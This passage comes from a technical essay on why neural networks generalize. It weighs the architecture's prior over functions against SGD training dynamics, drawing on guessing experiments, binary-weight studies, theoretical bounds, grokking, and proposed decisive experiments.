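Peleg and Hein used cross-entropy, under which the seven-bit ReLU networks had been largely insensitive to σ_w. The stopping rules may explain the difference. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 epochs (passes through the data). Once a network with large outputs classifies the data correctly, it has almost no loss, so its gradients vanish and its margins stay small, while a network with smaller outputs keeps training and widens its margins. Mingard and colleagues stopped every network as soon as it fitted the data, so this further training could not affect their results at any weight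 scale.

Guessing reached about 83% accuracy from 16 images on this task, where chance is 50%. By this measure, the prior alone supplies roughly 70% of well-initialized SGD's improvement over chance, and training supplies the rest. The proportion will differ between tasks, and 0 and 7 are easy digits to tell apart.

In another test, Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly. Further training improved test accuracy in almost all cases, so the networks that SGD reaches are unusual among those that fit, at least with so few examples. Extra width improved generalization in networks trained with SGD but hardly changed it in guessed networks. Extra depth made guessed networks generalize worse, and it either harmed SGD-trained networks or made no difference. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to training and the harm from depth to the architecture.

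Guessing becomes impractical beyond about 32 examples. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 examples by restricting all weights to +1 or −1 and using a method from statistical physics. They used a random walk through the weight settings to estimate how many have each combination of training and test accuracy. The table gives their results for the smallest of three networks on ten-class image tasks, where chance accuracy is 10%.

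| Data set | Training images | Typical fitting network | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Training roughly doubles the accuracy of a typical fitting network when there are 30 images, but with 600, such a network has most of the accuracy without training. This trend did not hold for a deeper network on digits, where the advantage of gradient descent grew from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. Still, the results suggest that the prior matters more as the training set grows, and that experiments with very small training sets exaggerate the role of the optimizer. Networks with binary weights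 may also differ from ordinary ones.

### Proofs on both sides

Theory suggests that the prior can play a large or small role, depending on the architecture. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study a ReLU network of width W and depth D whose weights are drawn uniformly from all bounded settings that fit n examples. They prove that if a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the target, the error is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

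A small network can be embedded in a large one in many ways, and each embedding can tolerate small changes to its weights, so functions that need only a small network occupy a disproportionately large volume of weight space. A large network with width W = 1,000 and depth D = 10 has about nine million parameters. If a network with width w = 5 and depth d = 3 can compute the target, the product wdWD is only 150,000. The proof doesn't involve an optimizer, and a related bound holds even when some training labels are wrong. So for ReLU networks, the architecture's bias toward functions that need only a small network can be sufficient for generalization.

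In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent is not always necessary for generalization. They study matrix factorization, in which a product of weight matrices, with or without activations between them, has to reproduce an unknown matrix from a limited number of measurements. The unknown matrix is simple in that it has low rank, so a few of its rows and columns determine the rest.

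For tanh and other odd activations, they show that as the width grows, the guessed matrix comes to predict new measurements no better than one drawn without looking at the data. Much as in the chaotic limit, the entries of the product become independent Gaussian variables, so the measured part of the matrix contains no information about the rest. Yet an earlier theorem shows that in the two-layer linear case, gradient descent from very small initial weights recovers the unknown matrix.

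Here a learner has an uninformative prior and still generalizes, because its training dynamics favour low-rank solutions. So a uniform prior does not by itself prevent a trained network from generalizing. The result doesn't transfer directly to chaotic networks, because the theorem that this learner generalizes requires tiny weights and the chaotic regime requires large ones. Alexander and colleagues also prove that in linear factorizations with normalized weights, guessing improves with depth and is almost always right when the factorization is deep enough.

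The two papers are compatible. Madhow and Wang's bound grows in proportion to W, so it gives no guarantee if the width increases while the number of examples stays fixed. Alexander and colleagues find that guessing fails in this same situation.

None of these studies compares guessed tanh networks at different values of σ_w, although this would be feasible for seven-bit functions. Even under a uniform prior, one random network in 2^16 fits a given set of 16 labels, so a sample of 10^8 networks, the number Mingard and colleagues drew to measure the prior, would contain about 1,500 that fit. Their errors at σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 could be compared with those of trained networks, without grouping by complexity. If generalization worsened as much in guessed networks as in trained ones, the prior would be enough to explain the decline.

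### Generalization that comes late

Networks with large initial weights sometimes start to generalize only long after they have fitted the training data, a phenomenon called grokking. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced it deliberately in *Omnigrok* (2022). They enlarged the initial weights of a ReLU network and trained it on 1,000 handwritten digits with squared error and a little weight decay. The network soon classified the training digits correctly but did badly on new ones. Much later, after weight decay had shrunk the weights, its test accuracy rose sharply.

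The experiments of Mingard and colleagues, which stopped at the first perfect fit, would have recorded this network as a failure.

Defenders of the prior-based account can reply, as Mingard does, that weight decay moves a chaotic tanh network back towards the ordered regime, which changes its effective prior. On this view, late generalization confirms the account, because test accuracy improves when the simplicity bias returns.

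The reply is plausible for tanh networks, but it doesn't work for the ReLU networks in *Omnigrok*. Their prior barely depends on the size of the weights, so the improvement must come from how weight size affects training.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues showed in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that weight decay is not necessary either. They obtained delayed generalization on a regression task with plain gradient descent. In their account, a network first fits the training data with its initial features, as in lazy training, and generalizes only later, when its features adapt to the target. A larger output scale prolongs the lazy phase, so they could control the delay by changing that scale.

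Training the seven-bit networks with σ_w = 8 far beyond zero training error would test these explanations. If weight decay restores generalization by restoring the prior, networks trained without it should continue to generalize poorly on simple targets. If the delay comes from slow feature learning, some of these networks should eventually improve without it. However, a network that has reached a very small loss may change too slowly for this test to be practical.

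### An experiment that could decide

Separating the causes requires changing the prior and the training dynamics independently. The simplest way is to multiply the output of a tanh network by a positive constant. This changes no classification, so P(f) stays the same, but it can make the initial function as large or small as we like relative to the labels. If σ_w = 8 networks generalized well on simple targets once their outputs were small enough, the weak prior could not have been the main cause of their poor generalization at the original scale.

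A more demanding test removes the initial function by training the difference between two copies of a network that start with identical weights, a method used by Zhang and colleagues. For very wide networks, this also preserves the prior in the relevant sense, because the difference between two independent random networks, divided by √2, has the same Gaussian distribution as a single one. The only change is that training starts from the zero function instead of a random one.

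Some improvement would be compatible with the prior-based account. When only the last layer is trained, starting from zero gives the average of the Bayesian posterior instead of a random draw from it, and an average usually predicts better. The right benchmark is therefore the accuracy of that average under the same prior. If fully trained networks were substantially more accurate, their training would be adding something that the prior lacks.

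It is harder to vary the prior while keeping the training dynamics the same, since the weights determine both. But one can alter the training kernel by choosing which layers to train. The wide erf networks with σ_w² = 4 provide a nearly matched pair:

| Network | Layers trained | Correlation of neighbouring strings in the prior | Relative value of the training kernel for the same strings |
|---|---|---|---|
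| Output at layer 5 | All | 0.424 | 0.168 |
| Output at layer 10 | Last only | 0.195 | 0.195 |

The shallower network has a much stronger bias toward giving neighbouring strings the same label, but its training kernel is slightly closer to diagonal. Giving each layer its own learning rate could match the kernels more closely. If the prior matters beyond its effect on the kernel, the shallower network should generalize better on simple targets. If only the kernel matters, the deeper one should do slightly better.

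In infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, a weak prior does cause errors, but only through the part of the initial function that remains after training. This follows from the formula for the trained output, and it means that P(f) has no separate influence on a network whose initial function is zero.

The outcome is uncertain for networks of ordinary width, whose kernels change during training. The experiment would therefore need networks like the ten-layer, 40-unit ones in which Mingard and colleagues found the effect, trained with both loss functions and well past the first perfect fit. Simple targets with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, such as a function that copies one bit, would be the most informative, because a network can't do well on them just by learning which label is more common.
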